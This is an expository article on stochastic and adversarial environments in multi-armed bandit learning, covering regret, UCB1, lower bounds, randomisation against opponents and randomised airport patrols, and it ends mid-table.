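# Stochastic and Adversarial Environments in Online Learning and Robust Optimization

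## What separates a random environment from a hostile one?

Online learning is the part of machine learning in which a learner makes repeated decisions, using the losses from earlier actions to choose later ones. The guarantees that theorists can prove for such a learner depend on how the losses arise. An asteroid does not react to being observed, so a longer record of its positions improves forecasts. But an attacker who notices a new defence changes plan, so the record of past attacks no longer describes the current plan. Stochastic guarantees assume that losses occur at random with fixed probabilities. Adversarial guarantees assume only that the losses lie in a known range, so they hold even if an opponent chooses the losses to do harm. Robust optimization applies the adversarial approach to planning by requiring a plan to remain valid for every parameter value in a stated "uncertainty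 set".

### The game, round by round

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A learner chooses among K options, called arms, over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner picks one arm, possibly by a random draw.
2. The environment sets a loss between 0 and 1 for each arm, without seeing the draw the learner has just made.
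3. The learner suffers the loss of the arm it picked. It then sees either that one loss or the losses of all K arms.

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the arm it chose. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one of several treatments never finds out how the same patient would have fared on another. Under full information, the learner sees every arm's loss after the round. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see every stock's price in the evening. Many papers count rewards instead of losses, but a reward of x is equivalent to a loss of 1 − x.

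An example with two arms, each a network route, illustrates most of what follows. Packets arrive late 40% of the time on arm 1 and 60% of the time on arm 2. A late packet is a loss of 1 and a punctual one a loss of 0, so the average losses are 0.4 and 0.6. The gap Δ, the difference in average loss between an arm and the best arm, is 0.2 for arm 2. Over T = 10,000 rounds, the total loss is about 4,000 for a learner that always chooses arm 1, 6,000 for one that always chooses arm 2, and 5,000 for one that tosses a fair coin each round.

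### What the loss-setter knows, and when

In a stochastic environment, each arm has a fixed probability distribution that is unknown to the learner. The environment draws each loss independently of all earlier losses and choices, and the distributions do not depend on the learner's algorithm. The two routes above, with their fixed odds, are an example.

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole table of losses, one entry for each arm in each round, before round 1. It may fully know the learner's method but cannot foresee the learner's random draws. The same average losses, 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, can now come from very different sequences of losses. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, the adversary could make arm 1 lose in each of the first 4,000 and arm 2 lose in each of the last 6,000, with no other losses. Arm 2 would look perfect and arm 1 useless in the early rounds, but arm 1 would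 still have the lower average loss over the full horizon.

An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing which arms the learner picked in earlier rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the example of a rigged casino whose owner watches how a gambler plays and resets the machines accordingly. They point out that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only if the learner randomises. An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's method can simulate the entire game beforehand, so it gains nothing by observing the learner's choices.

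None of these definitions requires malice. A route that slows down every evening is not stochastic in the sense used here, because its odds change. The oblivious model still covers it, since that model allows any table of losses. For the adaptive case, Slivkins mentions a website whose visitors gradually get used to a new layout and come to dislike the old one, so the site's own choices change its later losses. Calling an environment adversarial means that the analysis does not assume fixed odds, and a hostile opponent is a vivid example.

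The stochastic model is also a special case of the oblivious adversarial model, because an oblivious adversary may fill in the table with independent draws from unchanging distributions. A guarantee that holds for every table therefore also holds for the two routes with fixed odds. The converse does not hold, because a proof that relies on independent draws no longer applies when an adversary can choose the entries some other way.

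The stochastic model comes from *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), in which Robbins asked how to divide tosses between two coins of unknown bias. Lai and Robbins extended the question to any number of populations in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985). Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues brought the adversarial model into the bandit literature in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). They dropped every statistical assumption because the right one may be impossible to find in tasks such as packet routing.

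### Regret and pseudo-regret

Total loss is a poor measure of a learner, because an environment can make every arm bad. The usual yardstick is the best single arm. Write ℓₜ(a) for the loss of arm a in round t, and aₜ for the arm the learner picked. With sums over all T rounds,

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single arm in hindsight, measured on the losses that occurred. An opponent who sets every loss to 1 causes no regret, because no arm would have done better. To cause regret, the opponent has to leave one arm good and keep the learner from choosing it. The casino owner faces a similar constraint for a different reason. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remark, no gambler would come if every payout were zero.

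Regret is measured against the best fixed arm, so a learner that switches arms at the right time can have negative regret. In the table where arm 1 loses for the first 4,000 rounds and arm 2 for the last 6,000, a learner that stays on arm 2 loses 6,000 against arm 1's 4,000, for a regret of 2,000. A learner that plays arm 2 first and switches after round 4,000 loses nothing, so its regret is −4,000. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) uses the fact that regret can be negative in its proofs.

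Since learners and environments may both use chance, regret is in general a random number. Its average over that chance is the expected regret. Theorists often work with a more convenient quantity,

Pseudo-regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ)] − minₐ E[Σₜ ℓₜ(a)],

where E stands for the average over all the randomness in the game. The difference lies in when one picks the best arm. Slivkins calls the benchmark in regret the best arm "in hindsight", after all the losses are in, and the benchmark in pseudo-regret the best arm "in foresight", which someone who knew only the odds would choose. Hindsight can only make the benchmark harder to match, so pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret.

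When the odds are fixed, the pseudo-regret is the sum over all arms of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays it. For the two routes, this is 0.2 times the expected number of rounds on arm 2. The coin-tossing learner plays arm 2 in about 5,000 rounds and has a pseudo-regret of 1,000.

Expected regret can exceed pseudo-regret through luck alone. Suppose that both routes are late exactly half the time. Every learner then has a pseudo-regret of zero, because neither route is a mistake. After 10,000 rounds, however, one route will usually have been late less often than the other. On average, the luckier route will have been late about 28 fewer times than the 5,000 that any learner should expect. The expected regret is therefore about 28, and no learner could reduce it. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) show in *The best of both worlds* that, with fixed odds, expected regret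 exceeds pseudo-regret by at most √(½ T log K), where log is the natural logarithm. This limit is about 59 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. In the running example the difference is close to zero, since luck is very unlikely to make up a deficit of 2,000. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi nevertheless give this effect as their reason for stating stochastic results in pseudo-regret, because random fluctuations of order √T would otherwise obscure any finer bound.

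An adaptive adversary can make pseudo-regret and expected regret differ much more. Suppose it sets both losses to 0 in round 1, then gives the arm the learner picked a loss of 1 in every later round and the other arm a loss of 0. A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round loses about 5,000. Each arm's expected total, averaged over the first toss, is also about 5,000, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But in every play of the game, one arm has no loss at all, so the regret is about 5,000. According to Auer and Chiang, a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every choice of losses also bounds expected regret if the adversary is oblivious, but not necessarily if it is adaptive. Against an adaptive adversary, the expectation must cover both the learner's draws and the adversary's choice of losses, a convention that *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*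 (2026) still follows.

Ordinary regret is hard to interpret against an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices, because that adversary might have treated a learner that stuck to one arm quite differently. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret to take that reaction into account.

### How fast regret grows

Researchers compare methods by how regret grows with the horizon. "Grows like log T" and "grows like √T" mean that regret stays within a constant multiple of those functions. With the constant set to 1 for the first two rows, the sizes are these:

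| Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.0009, falling to 0.00001 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01, falling to 0.001 |
| 0.08 × T | 800 | 80,000 | 0.08 at both horizons |

Making a game a hundred times longer multiplies √T by ten and adds less than five to log T. Regret that grows like √T or log T therefore grows more slowly than T, so regret divided by T, which is the difference between the learner's average loss and the best arm's, shrinks towards zero. If the best arm averages 0.4, a learner with a regret of √T averages 0.41 after 10,000 rounds and 0.401 after a million. A learner with sublinear regret catches up with the best arm in this sense, but both may still have a high average loss.

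The last row of the table shows a rule that Robbins analysed, which stays with the same coin after a win and switches after a loss. On the two routes, this rule leaves arm 1 after 40% of its rounds there and arm 2 after 60%, so in the long run it spends 60% of its time on arm 1 and 40% on arm 2. Its average loss is 0.48, which is better than choosing by coin toss, but it stays 0.08 per round worse than always choosing arm 1, because the rule uses only the result of the latest round. Robbins then gave a rule whose average winnings approach those of the better coin, for every pair of coins. It tests each coin at preset rounds that become less and less frequent, and otherwise plays whichever coin has the better average so far.

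At moderate horizons, a logarithmic bound with a large constant can be worse than a √T bound. For example, 50 log T is about 460 at T = 10,000, while √T is 100. The logarithmic bound is smaller only at longer horizons, such as a million rounds, where it is about 691 and √T is 1,000.

### "For this distribution" and "for every sequence"

The best known guarantees are of order log T for fixed odds and of order √T for arbitrary losses, and it is tempting to read the difference as the price of having an enemy. Auer and colleagues reject that reading. With the number of arms held fixed, the two guarantees are:

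- Fixed odds: for every set of distributions there is a constant c such that pseudo-regret stays below c log T once T is large.
- Any losses: there is a constant c such that, for every T and every sequence of losses, expected regret stays below c√T.

The two guarantees differ in what the constant c may depend on. When losses are drawn from fixed distributions, c may depend on those distributions. It can be very large if the arms are nearly equal, but it does not change as T grows. When losses are arbitrary, a single c must work for every loss sequence and every horizon.

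Auer and colleagues proved a lower bound that involves no opponent, showing that this order, rather than hostility, produces the gap. For any learner and any T of at least K, there are K ordinary, unchanging distributions on which its expected regret is at least √(KT)/20. For two arms, that is about 7 at 10,000 rounds and 71 at a million. The bound relies on choosing the odds after fixing the horizon. With 10,000 rounds to play, let the two arms differ by Δ = 0.01. Telling apart two coins that close takes on the order of 1/Δ² = 10,000 tosses, which is the entire game. The learner will spend a good share of its rounds on the wrong arm, losing 0.01 on average each time, for a total of order 100, or √T. With a million rounds, a gap of 0.001 also gives regret of order √T. This does not happen with the two routes because their gap stays at 0.2 as the game gets longer.

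A fair comparison sets the worst random environment against the worst hostile one. A minimax guarantee is the best bound that any method can secure against the worst environment in a stated class, and for the class of all fixed odds it is of order √T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that a learner that randomises can keep its regret against an adversary to essentially the same level. By this measure, a hostile environment is hardly worse than the worst random one. The stochastic assumption allows the guarantee to depend on the particular odds, so it can be much better than √T when those odds are favourable and stay fixed.

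Robbins considered both questions in 1952. He wrote that it would be interesting to know the minimax rule for two coins, which minimizes the worst expected shortfall over all pairs of biases. He then turned to what he called a much simpler problem, whether any rule's average payoff approaches the better coin's for each fixed pair.

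## Why does regret grow only logarithmically when the odds are fixed?

For the two routes, pseudo-regret is 0.2 times the expected number of rounds on arm 2. That number can grow as slowly as log T because averages of repeated draws settle quickly, so a few hundred tries are enough to identify a route that is late 60% of the time.

### How many tries expose a bad arm

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray. Take n independent draws between 0 and 1, all with mean μ. For any ε > 0,

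P(average ≥ μ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

and the same limit applies to the probability that the average is at most μ − ε. The chance of an error of a given size thus falls exponentially with the number of draws.

Suppose that a learner tries each route n times and then stays with the one that has the lower average. It ends up on arm 2 only if at least one average is wrong by Δ/2 = 0.1 or more, which has a probability of at most 2e^(−nΔ²/2). This limit is 0.27 after 100 tries of each route and 0.00009 after 500. A wrong choice costs Δ in every remaining round, or up to ΔT in all, so the learner needs an error probability of about 1/T to keep the expected cost of a mistake from growing. Setting e^(−nΔ²/2) equal to 1/T gives

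n = 2 ln T / Δ².

For the two routes and 10,000 rounds, that is 461 tries of each. Trying arm 1 adds no regret and each try of arm 2 adds 0.2, for a total of about 92. The risk of a wrong final choice adds at most 0.4. In general, about log T / Δ² tries that each add Δ give a regret of about log T / Δ. A game a hundred times longer needs an error probability a hundred times smaller, which takes only 230 more tries of each route.

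This calculation assumes that the learner knows Δ. If it knows only T, it can still fix the number of tries in advance, and Slivkins shows that T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) tries per arm is a good choice for two arms. The regret guarantee is then of the same order, which is far worse than logarithmic. In the example of the two routes, the learner tests arm 2 for 973 rounds when T is 10,000, and for about 24,000 when T is a million. To reach the logarithmic rate without knowing Δ, a learner has to use the results to decide how long to keep testing.

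### UCB1, step by step

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule of this kind. They called it UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Their version adds a bonus to each arm's average reward. With losses, the rule subtracts an allowance instead:

1. Play each arm once.
2. Before every later round, compute an index for each arm: its average loss so far minus √(2 ln t / s), where t is the number of rounds played so far and s is the number of times the learner has played that arm.
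3. Play the arm with the lowest index.

The index is an optimistic estimate of an arm's average loss, roughly the lowest value plausible given the data. An arm can have a low index because its losses have been low or because the learner has rarely tried it.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the observed averages equal the true ones, 0.4 and 0.6. If UCB1 has played arm 2 in 100 of those rounds, arm 2's index is 0.6 − 0.372 = 0.228 and arm 1's is 0.4 − 0.124 = 0.276, so UCB1 plays arm 2. If it has played arm 2 in 200 rounds, arm 2's index is 0.337 and arm 1's is 0.269, so it plays arm 1. While UCB1 plays arm 1, ln t keeps rising and slowly lowers arm 2's index, so UCB1 never drops an arm for good but returns to it less and less often.

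Auer and colleagues proved that, for any distributions on losses between 0 and 1 and any T,

pseudo-regret ≤ 8 Σₐ (ln T / Δₐ) + (1 + π²/3) Σₐ Δₐ,

where Δₐ is the gap of arm a and the sums run over the arms with a positive gap. For the two routes at T = 10,000, the bound is about 369. The proof starts from the observation that UCB1 plays arm 2 only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Arm 1 has had bad luck, and its average loss exceeds 0.4 by at least its allowance.
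- Arm 2 has had good luck, and its average loss is below 0.6 by at least its allowance.
- Arm 2 has had too few tries, and its allowance is still above Δ/2 = 0.1.

If none of these conditions holds, the index of arm 1 is below 0.4 and the index of arm 2 is above 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4, so UCB1 plays arm 1. The allowance of arm 2 drops to 0.1 after 8 ln T / Δ² tries, or about 1,842. After that, UCB1 plays arm 2 only if arm 1 has had bad luck or arm 2 has had good luck. Hoeffding's inequality, with ε equal to the allowance, bounds the probability of each by t⁻⁴ for each possible number of tries. Summing over all rounds and all possible numbers of tries shows that luck accounts for at most π²/3, or about 3.3, expected plays of arm 2.

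### Where the argument needs fixed odds

The proof relies on fixed averages from the start, because it adds exactly Δ to the regret for each play of arm 2. If the routes' odds drifted, the amount added would depend on when the play happened.

Hoeffding's inequality, as stated above, also assumes independence, but the proof needs only a weaker condition. Auer and colleagues note that it is enough for each draw from an arm to have expected value μ conditional on that arm's earlier draws, so the average must stay fixed but the draws need not be fully independent. The arms may also depend on one another, as when a storm delays packets on both routes.

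A subtler difficulty is that the learner's own results decide how often it tries an arm. Slivkins points out that the draws may therefore not be independent given their number. Suppose a learner tries arm 2 twice and returns to it only if both packets were late. Whenever it stops at two tries, at least one packet was on time, and the average lateness in those cases is 37.5% instead of 60%. Slivkins therefore imagines each arm's losses written on a tape in advance, with the learner's j-th play of the arm reading the j-th entry. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first j entries for every fixed j, and adding up the error probabilities over all j bounds the chance of an error at whichever j the learner reaches. This works because an entry has the same distribution whether the learner reads it in round 50 or round 5,000.

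The proof relies on fixed odds again once UCB1 has nearly stopped playing arm 2. Neglecting an arm is safe only if its past results still reflect its current odds. If a neglected arm improves, UCB1's regret can grow in proportion to T.

### Why a good learner must keep sampling bad arms

A learner that always plays arm 1 has no pseudo-regret on the two routes. If the routes swapped their odds, however, it would lose 0.2 per round forever. Lai and Robbins ruled out such lucky guesses in 1985 by considering only learners that do well on every problem. In the version for losses of 0 or 1 that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove, the learner's expected number of plays of each inferior arm must grow more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the odds. For every such learner, as T grows,

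pseudo-regret / ln T is eventually at least Σₐ Δₐ / KL(μₐ, μ*), up to an error that vanishes,

where μₐ is the average loss of arm a, μ* is that of the best arm, and

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one draw provides, on average, that the chance of a loss is p and not q. For the two routes, it is KL(0.6, 0.4) = 0.0811. The rate is therefore 0.2/0.0811, or about 2.5, times ln T. This is about 23 at T = 10,000 and 34 at T = 1,000,000, which correspond to 114 and 170 tries of arm 2.

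The logarithmic rate comes from the need to do well on both the original two-route problem and an altered one in which arm 2 is late just under 40% of the time and is therefore the better arm. The learner can tell the two problems apart only by trying arm 2. A record of s tries that shows arm 2 late 60% of the time is about e^(0.0811s) times less likely in the altered problem than in the original, but it is still possible. A learner that gives up on arm 2 after such a record will, in the altered problem, abandon the better arm with a probability of about e^(−0.0811s) and play the wrong one for nearly all T rounds. To do well on both problems, the learner must keep T × e^(−0.0811s) small, so s has to reach about ln T / 0.0811. Because a longer game puts more rounds at stake, the learner can never stop testing arm 2 for good.

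In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) turned this comparison into a short proof. Let x be the expected share of rounds spent on arm 2 in the original problem, and y the same share in the altered one. They show that the expected number of tries of arm 2 in the original problem, multiplied by the divergence between arm 2's two versions, is at least KL(x, y). For a learner that does well on both problems, x tends to 0 and y tends to 1 so fast that KL(x, y) grows like ln T. Dividing by the divergence gives the bound.

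The bound applies to average regret, which rare runs with very large losses can dominate. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, studied a version of UCB1 with a much smaller allowance and normally distributed noise. In a typical run, its losses from inferior arms grow only slightly faster than log log T, but its expected losses must still grow at least as fast as log T. Part of a good learner's testing therefore protects against rare errors that cause very large losses.

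### How close UCB1 comes

UCB1's proved bound has a leading constant of 8/Δ = 40, about 16 times the Lai–Robbins rate of 2.5. Much of that excess comes from the proof rather than the algorithm itself. Han and colleagues show that, with normally distributed noise, the number of plays of each arm settles near the point where all the indices are equal. For the two routes, that point is about 310 rounds on arm 2 at T = 10,000, or a pseudo-regret of about 62. The result should also hold approximately for losses of 0 and 1.

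| Pseudo-regret on the two routes | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins rate | 23 | 34 |
| UCB1, estimated from equal indices | 62 | 131 |
| UCB1, proved bound | 369 | 553 |
| Number of tries fixed in advance from T alone | 195 | 4,800 |

Other rules come closer to the Lai–Robbins rate. Auer and colleagues describe a variant, UCB2, whose leading constant can come arbitrarily close to 1/(2Δ), which is 2.5 here. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that KL-UCB, which builds its index from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes arbitrarily close to that rate for losses of 0 and 1.

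The figures of 23 and 34 come from an asymptotic formula, so a good learner can have a lower pseudo-regret at a particular horizon. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a rule that plays each arm with the current probability that it is the best, on six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Its regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed below that formula's lower bound unless T was extremely large. They divide the game into an early phase in which the learner plays all arms about equally, a transition, and a final logarithmic phase that many applications never reach. For two arms with average losses of 0.50 and 0.51, their results imply that the early phase lasts at least 625 rounds. Until then, any learner that always gives the best arm at least an equal share of the rounds can expect to spend at least a quarter of them on the worse arm.

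### What happens when the gap is small

Regret grows logarithmically when the gap between the arms' average losses stays fixed as T grows. Random losses alone do not guarantee this rate. The table below keeps T at 10,000 and varies the gap between two arms whose average losses are equally far from one half, one above and one below.

| Gap Δ | Lai–Robbins formula | Always playing the worse arm | UCB1, estimated from equal indices |
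|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 2,000 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 500 | 96 |
| 0.02 | 230 | 200 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 100 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 4,605 | 10 | 5 |

For gaps of 0.02 and below, the formula gives more regret than a learner would incur by choosing the worse arm every time. Han and colleagues prove that it describes UCB1 accurately only if the gaps are much larger than the noise level times √(K log T / T). UCB1's actual regret is highest at an intermediate gap, here a little above 0.05, where each mistake still adds substantial regret but is already hard to detect.

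A bound that does not depend on the gap must hold in this worst case. Slivkins derives one by splitting the arms at a threshold ε. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, however often the learner plays them. Each of the other arms adds at most about log T / ε, so together they add at most about K log T / ε. The two bounds are equal when ε = √(K log T / T), which gives UCB1 a regret bound of order √(KT log T) for every set of distributions.

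No learner can do much better, because any method needs on the order of 1/Δ² tries to detect a gap of Δ. Chi (2023), in *Multi-arm bandits*, works this out for distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of error either way, the test needs at least 2,025 tosses, and about 60,000 are guaranteed to be enough.

Chi then proves a lower bound of order √(KT) for normally distributed losses with a variance of 1. In the original problem, arm 1 is better than all the others by Δ = √((K − 1)/(4T)), which is 0.005 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. The learner tries at least one of the other arms no more than T/(K − 1) times on average. The altered problem lowers that arm's average loss by 2Δ, which makes it the best arm by Δ. If the learner spends at least half its rounds on this arm, it loses at least ΔT/2 in the original problem, and if it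 spends fewer, it loses at least ΔT/2 in the altered one. Because the learner tries this arm so rarely, its records in the two problems are similar enough that the probabilities of these failures add up to at least 0.30. The pseudo-regret is therefore at least √((K − 1)T)/27 on at least one of the problems. The bound of √(KT)/20 for losses of 0 and 1 uses the same kind of comparison, with a gap of about √(K/T).

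In both proofs, the gap is chosen based on the horizon, whereas the logarithmic guarantee holds the gap fixed as the horizon grows. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to older theory in their field, which held the problem size fixed as the amount of data grew without limit. In their view, such results offer little guidance when data are scarce.

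MOSS, a modified UCB rule that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, has both a worst-case guarantee and one that depends on the gap. Its regret is at most a constant times the smaller of √(KT) and (K/Δ) log(TΔ²/K), where Δ is the smallest positive gap. By contrast, Han and colleagues prove that UCB1's worst-case regret is larger than √(KT) by a factor of order √(log T).

The lower bound of order √(KT) also applies in the adversarial setting, where the regret of Exp3, a randomised method for arbitrary losses, comes within a logarithmic factor of it. When the odds are fixed, a learner can exploit a clear gap between the best option and the others.

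## Why must a learner randomise against an opponent?

Like any deterministic learner, UCB1 always picks the same arm given the same record of losses. This does no harm when each arm's loss probabilities are fixed, but an opponent who knows the rule can work out every choice in advance.

### How to defeat any deterministic learner

The opponent fills in its table of losses one round at a time:

1. It computes which arm the learner will pick in round 1, gives that arm a loss of 1 and gives every other arm a loss of 0.
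2. It works out what the learner will then have seen, computes the next pick and fills in the next round in the same way.
3. It continues until round T.

The learner loses 1 in every round, for a total of T. The table contains exactly T losses across K arms, so at least one arm has no more than T/K of them. Regret is therefore at least T(1 − 1/K). Over 10,000 rounds, that is 5,000 for two arms and 9,000 for ten. The opponent can do all of this before the game starts, so even an oblivious adversary can defeat a deterministic learner. Slivkins states the result for full information, so seeing every arm's loss does not help. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) presents the same obstacle as Cover's impossibility result.

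An opponent can make UCB1 lose every round with a simple table in which arm 1 has a loss of 1 in odd rounds and arm 2 has a loss of 1 in even rounds. Both arms' observed averages stay at 1, so the arm with fewer tries always has the lower index, and UCB1 alternates between them. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB1 loses 10,000, while each arm on its own loses 5,000. Two routes that happened to jam in alternate rounds would cause the same loss without an opponent.

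The opponent can also produce the same average losses as in the running example. It alternates the loss between the two arms for 8,000 rounds, then makes arm 2 lose in each of the last 2,000, so that arm 1 averages 0.4 and arm 2 averages 0.6. If UCB1 breaks ties in favour of arm 1, it loses in all of the first 8,000 rounds and in none of the others, for a regret of 4,000. With fixed odds and the same averages, its pseudo-regret was at most 369.

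Allowing the learner to sit out some rounds does not remove the need to randomise. In an example from *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020), a deterministic learner predicts 0 or 1 in each round, or abstains and incurs a loss of c. It competes with two experts, one always predicting 0 and the other always predicting 1. The opponent makes every prediction of the learner wrong, and when the learner abstains, the opponent makes the better expert right. The learner's loss is too high whether it mostly predicts or mostly abstains, and its regret over T rounds is at least cT/2, which is 500 over 10,000 rounds if c is 0.1.

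### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A bandit round with two arms can work the same way. The learner picks an arm, the opponent picks the arm to carry the loss, and the learner loses 1 if the choices match.

A learner that must announce its arm first loses 1 for certain, but it loses nothing if the opponent must announce first. This is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's loss is the other's gain. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that moving first in such a game can only be a disadvantage.

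Now suppose that the learner announces only a probability p of playing arm 1. The opponent can cause an expected loss of p by targeting arm 1, or 1 − p by targeting arm 2. The larger of the two is smallest at p = ½, so a learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected loss of ½ whatever the opponent does. The opponent can prevent a lower expected loss by tossing its own fair coin to choose which arm to target. Moving first is therefore no disadvantage when both sides can randomise.

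In 1928 von Neumann proved that this holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Let M be the table of losses, with a row for each choice of the learner and a column for each choice of the opponent. If the learner draws its row with probabilities p and the opponent draws its column with probabilities q, the expected loss is pᵀMq, and

min_p max_q pᵀMq = max_q min_p pᵀMq = v.

On the left, the learner announces its probabilities first, and on the right, the opponent does. Both sides equal v, the value of the game. A randomised choice is called a mixed strategy. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) explains that an optimal mixed strategy guarantees the value against every opposing strategy. The learner can therefore publish its probabilities without weakening the guarantee.

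The best probabilities are often unequal. Suppose a late packet causes a loss of 1 on arm 1 but only 0.5 on arm 2. A learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5 when the opponent targets arm 1. If it plays arm 1 with probability ⅓ instead, its expected loss is ⅓ whichever arm the opponent targets.

Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can be used to compute these probabilities and to prove the theorem. The learner looks for the smallest v for which some p keeps the expected loss at or below v against each single choice of the opponent. It can ignore the opponent's mixed strategies, because the expected loss against one of these is an average of the losses against single choices. The opponent's problem is the "dual" of this program, and by the duality theorem the two have the same optimal value. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*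 (2019) shows that, conversely, von Neumann's theorem implies the duality theorem.

A bandit game of T rounds is also a zero-sum game, in which the learner chooses a method, the opponent chooses a table of losses, and the payoff is the regret. When the losses are 0 or 1, the minimax theorem applies directly. The lowest worst-case expected regret a randomised learner can guarantee equals the highest expected regret an opponent can force by drawing its table at random from a distribution it announces beforehand. Some distribution over tables is therefore as hard for the learner as any deliberately chosen table, although the entries of a table drawn from it need not be independent.

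Randomising alone is not enough to keep regret low. On the alternating table where UCB1 performs badly, a learner that tosses a fair coin loses 5,000 on average, give or take about 50, and has an expected regret of zero. But on the table with averages of 0.4 and 0.6, its expected regret is 1,000. A good learner must also shift its probabilities towards the arms that have done well, as Exp3 does. If an opponent then keeps targeting the arm the learner is most likely to choose, that arm's record worsens and the learner becomes less likely to choose it.

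### The current draw must stay hidden

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe randomising as a way to surprise the adversary. This works only if the adversary cannot see the current draw, though it may know the learner's current probabilities.

If the opponent sees that draw before it sets the losses, it can give the drawn arm a loss of 1 and every other arm a loss of 0. The learner again loses T while some arm loses at most T/K, so the learner's regret is at least T(1 − 1/K) in every run of the game, whatever probabilities it uses. An opponent that can predict the draws can do the same. For example, a program that takes its random numbers from a generator is effectively deterministic to an opponent that knows the generator's starting value.

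*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* explicitly assumes that any randomness the adversary uses is independent of the learner's draws. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) also limits what the adversary knows, letting it react to the learner's earlier choices but not to the current draw. It therefore uses a randomised learner and seeks guarantees on regret, either in expectation or with high probability.

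### When a learner can do without chance

UCB1 needs no random draws when the odds are fixed, because the environment does not respond to its rule. Even against an opponent, a learner may not need to randomise if it can blend its actions. Suppose a sender can split each round's traffic, with a share x on arm 1 and the rest on arm 2, and its loss is xℓₜ(1) + (1 − x)ℓₜ(2). A learner that sends everything over arm 1 with probability x, and otherwise over arm 2, has the same expected loss. Blending is at least as good as drawing at random whenever the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of two actions never exceeds the average of their losses.

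Online gradient descent is a deterministic method for this setting. After each round, it moves the split a small step in the direction that would have lowered the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ, cut off at 0 and 1, where gₜ = ℓₜ(1) − ℓₜ(2).

The step size η is a small positive number. To bound the regret, let u be the best fixed share in hindsight, which is 0 or 1 here. The update gives

(xₜ₊₁ − u)² ≤ (xₜ − u)² − 2ηgₜ(xₜ − u) + η²gₜ².

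The quantity gₜ(xₜ − u) is the learner's extra loss in round t compared with u. If the learner starts from an even split, the squared distance to u starts at ¼, and it can never fall below zero. Adding up the inequality over all rounds therefore gives

regret ≤ 1/(8η) + ηT/2.

With η = 1/(2√T), the bound is √T/2, or 50 for 10,000 rounds, and it holds for every table of losses. An opponent can compute each split in advance, but a loss on one route affects only the traffic on that route and makes the sender move traffic away from it. However, the method requires the sender to know the losses on both routes after each round.

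Many actions cannot be blended in this way. A doctor usually cannot perform half of each of two operations on a patient, and a police force cannot put a fifth of a checkpoint on each of five roads.

### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used game theory to randomise their checkpoints since August 2007 and their dog patrols since that November. Researchers at the University of Southern California built the software, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes). As far as its developers know, it was the first deployed use of game theory for operational security recommendations, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). The police had previously rotated their checkpoints with some random changes. But *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that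 no checkpoint appeared in the same place on two consecutive days. An attacker who noticed this would know that a road with a checkpoint one day would not have one in the same place the next.

ARMOR models the problem as a Stackelberg security game. The police move first by committing to a set of probabilities. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks the target with the highest expected gain, without knowing that day's draw. The game need not be zero-sum, because an attacker might gain publicity even from being caught.

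Jain and colleagues give an example of a target where an attacker gains 30 if the police are absent and loses 10 if they are present, while the police lose 20 or gain 5. Call this terminal A. Add a less valuable terminal B, where the attacker gains or loses 10 and the police lose or gain 5. With one dog team, the expected results are as follows, where a negative loss is a gain:

| Share of time at A | Attacker's gain at A | Attacker's gain at B | Police loss if A is the target | Police loss if B is the target |
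|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
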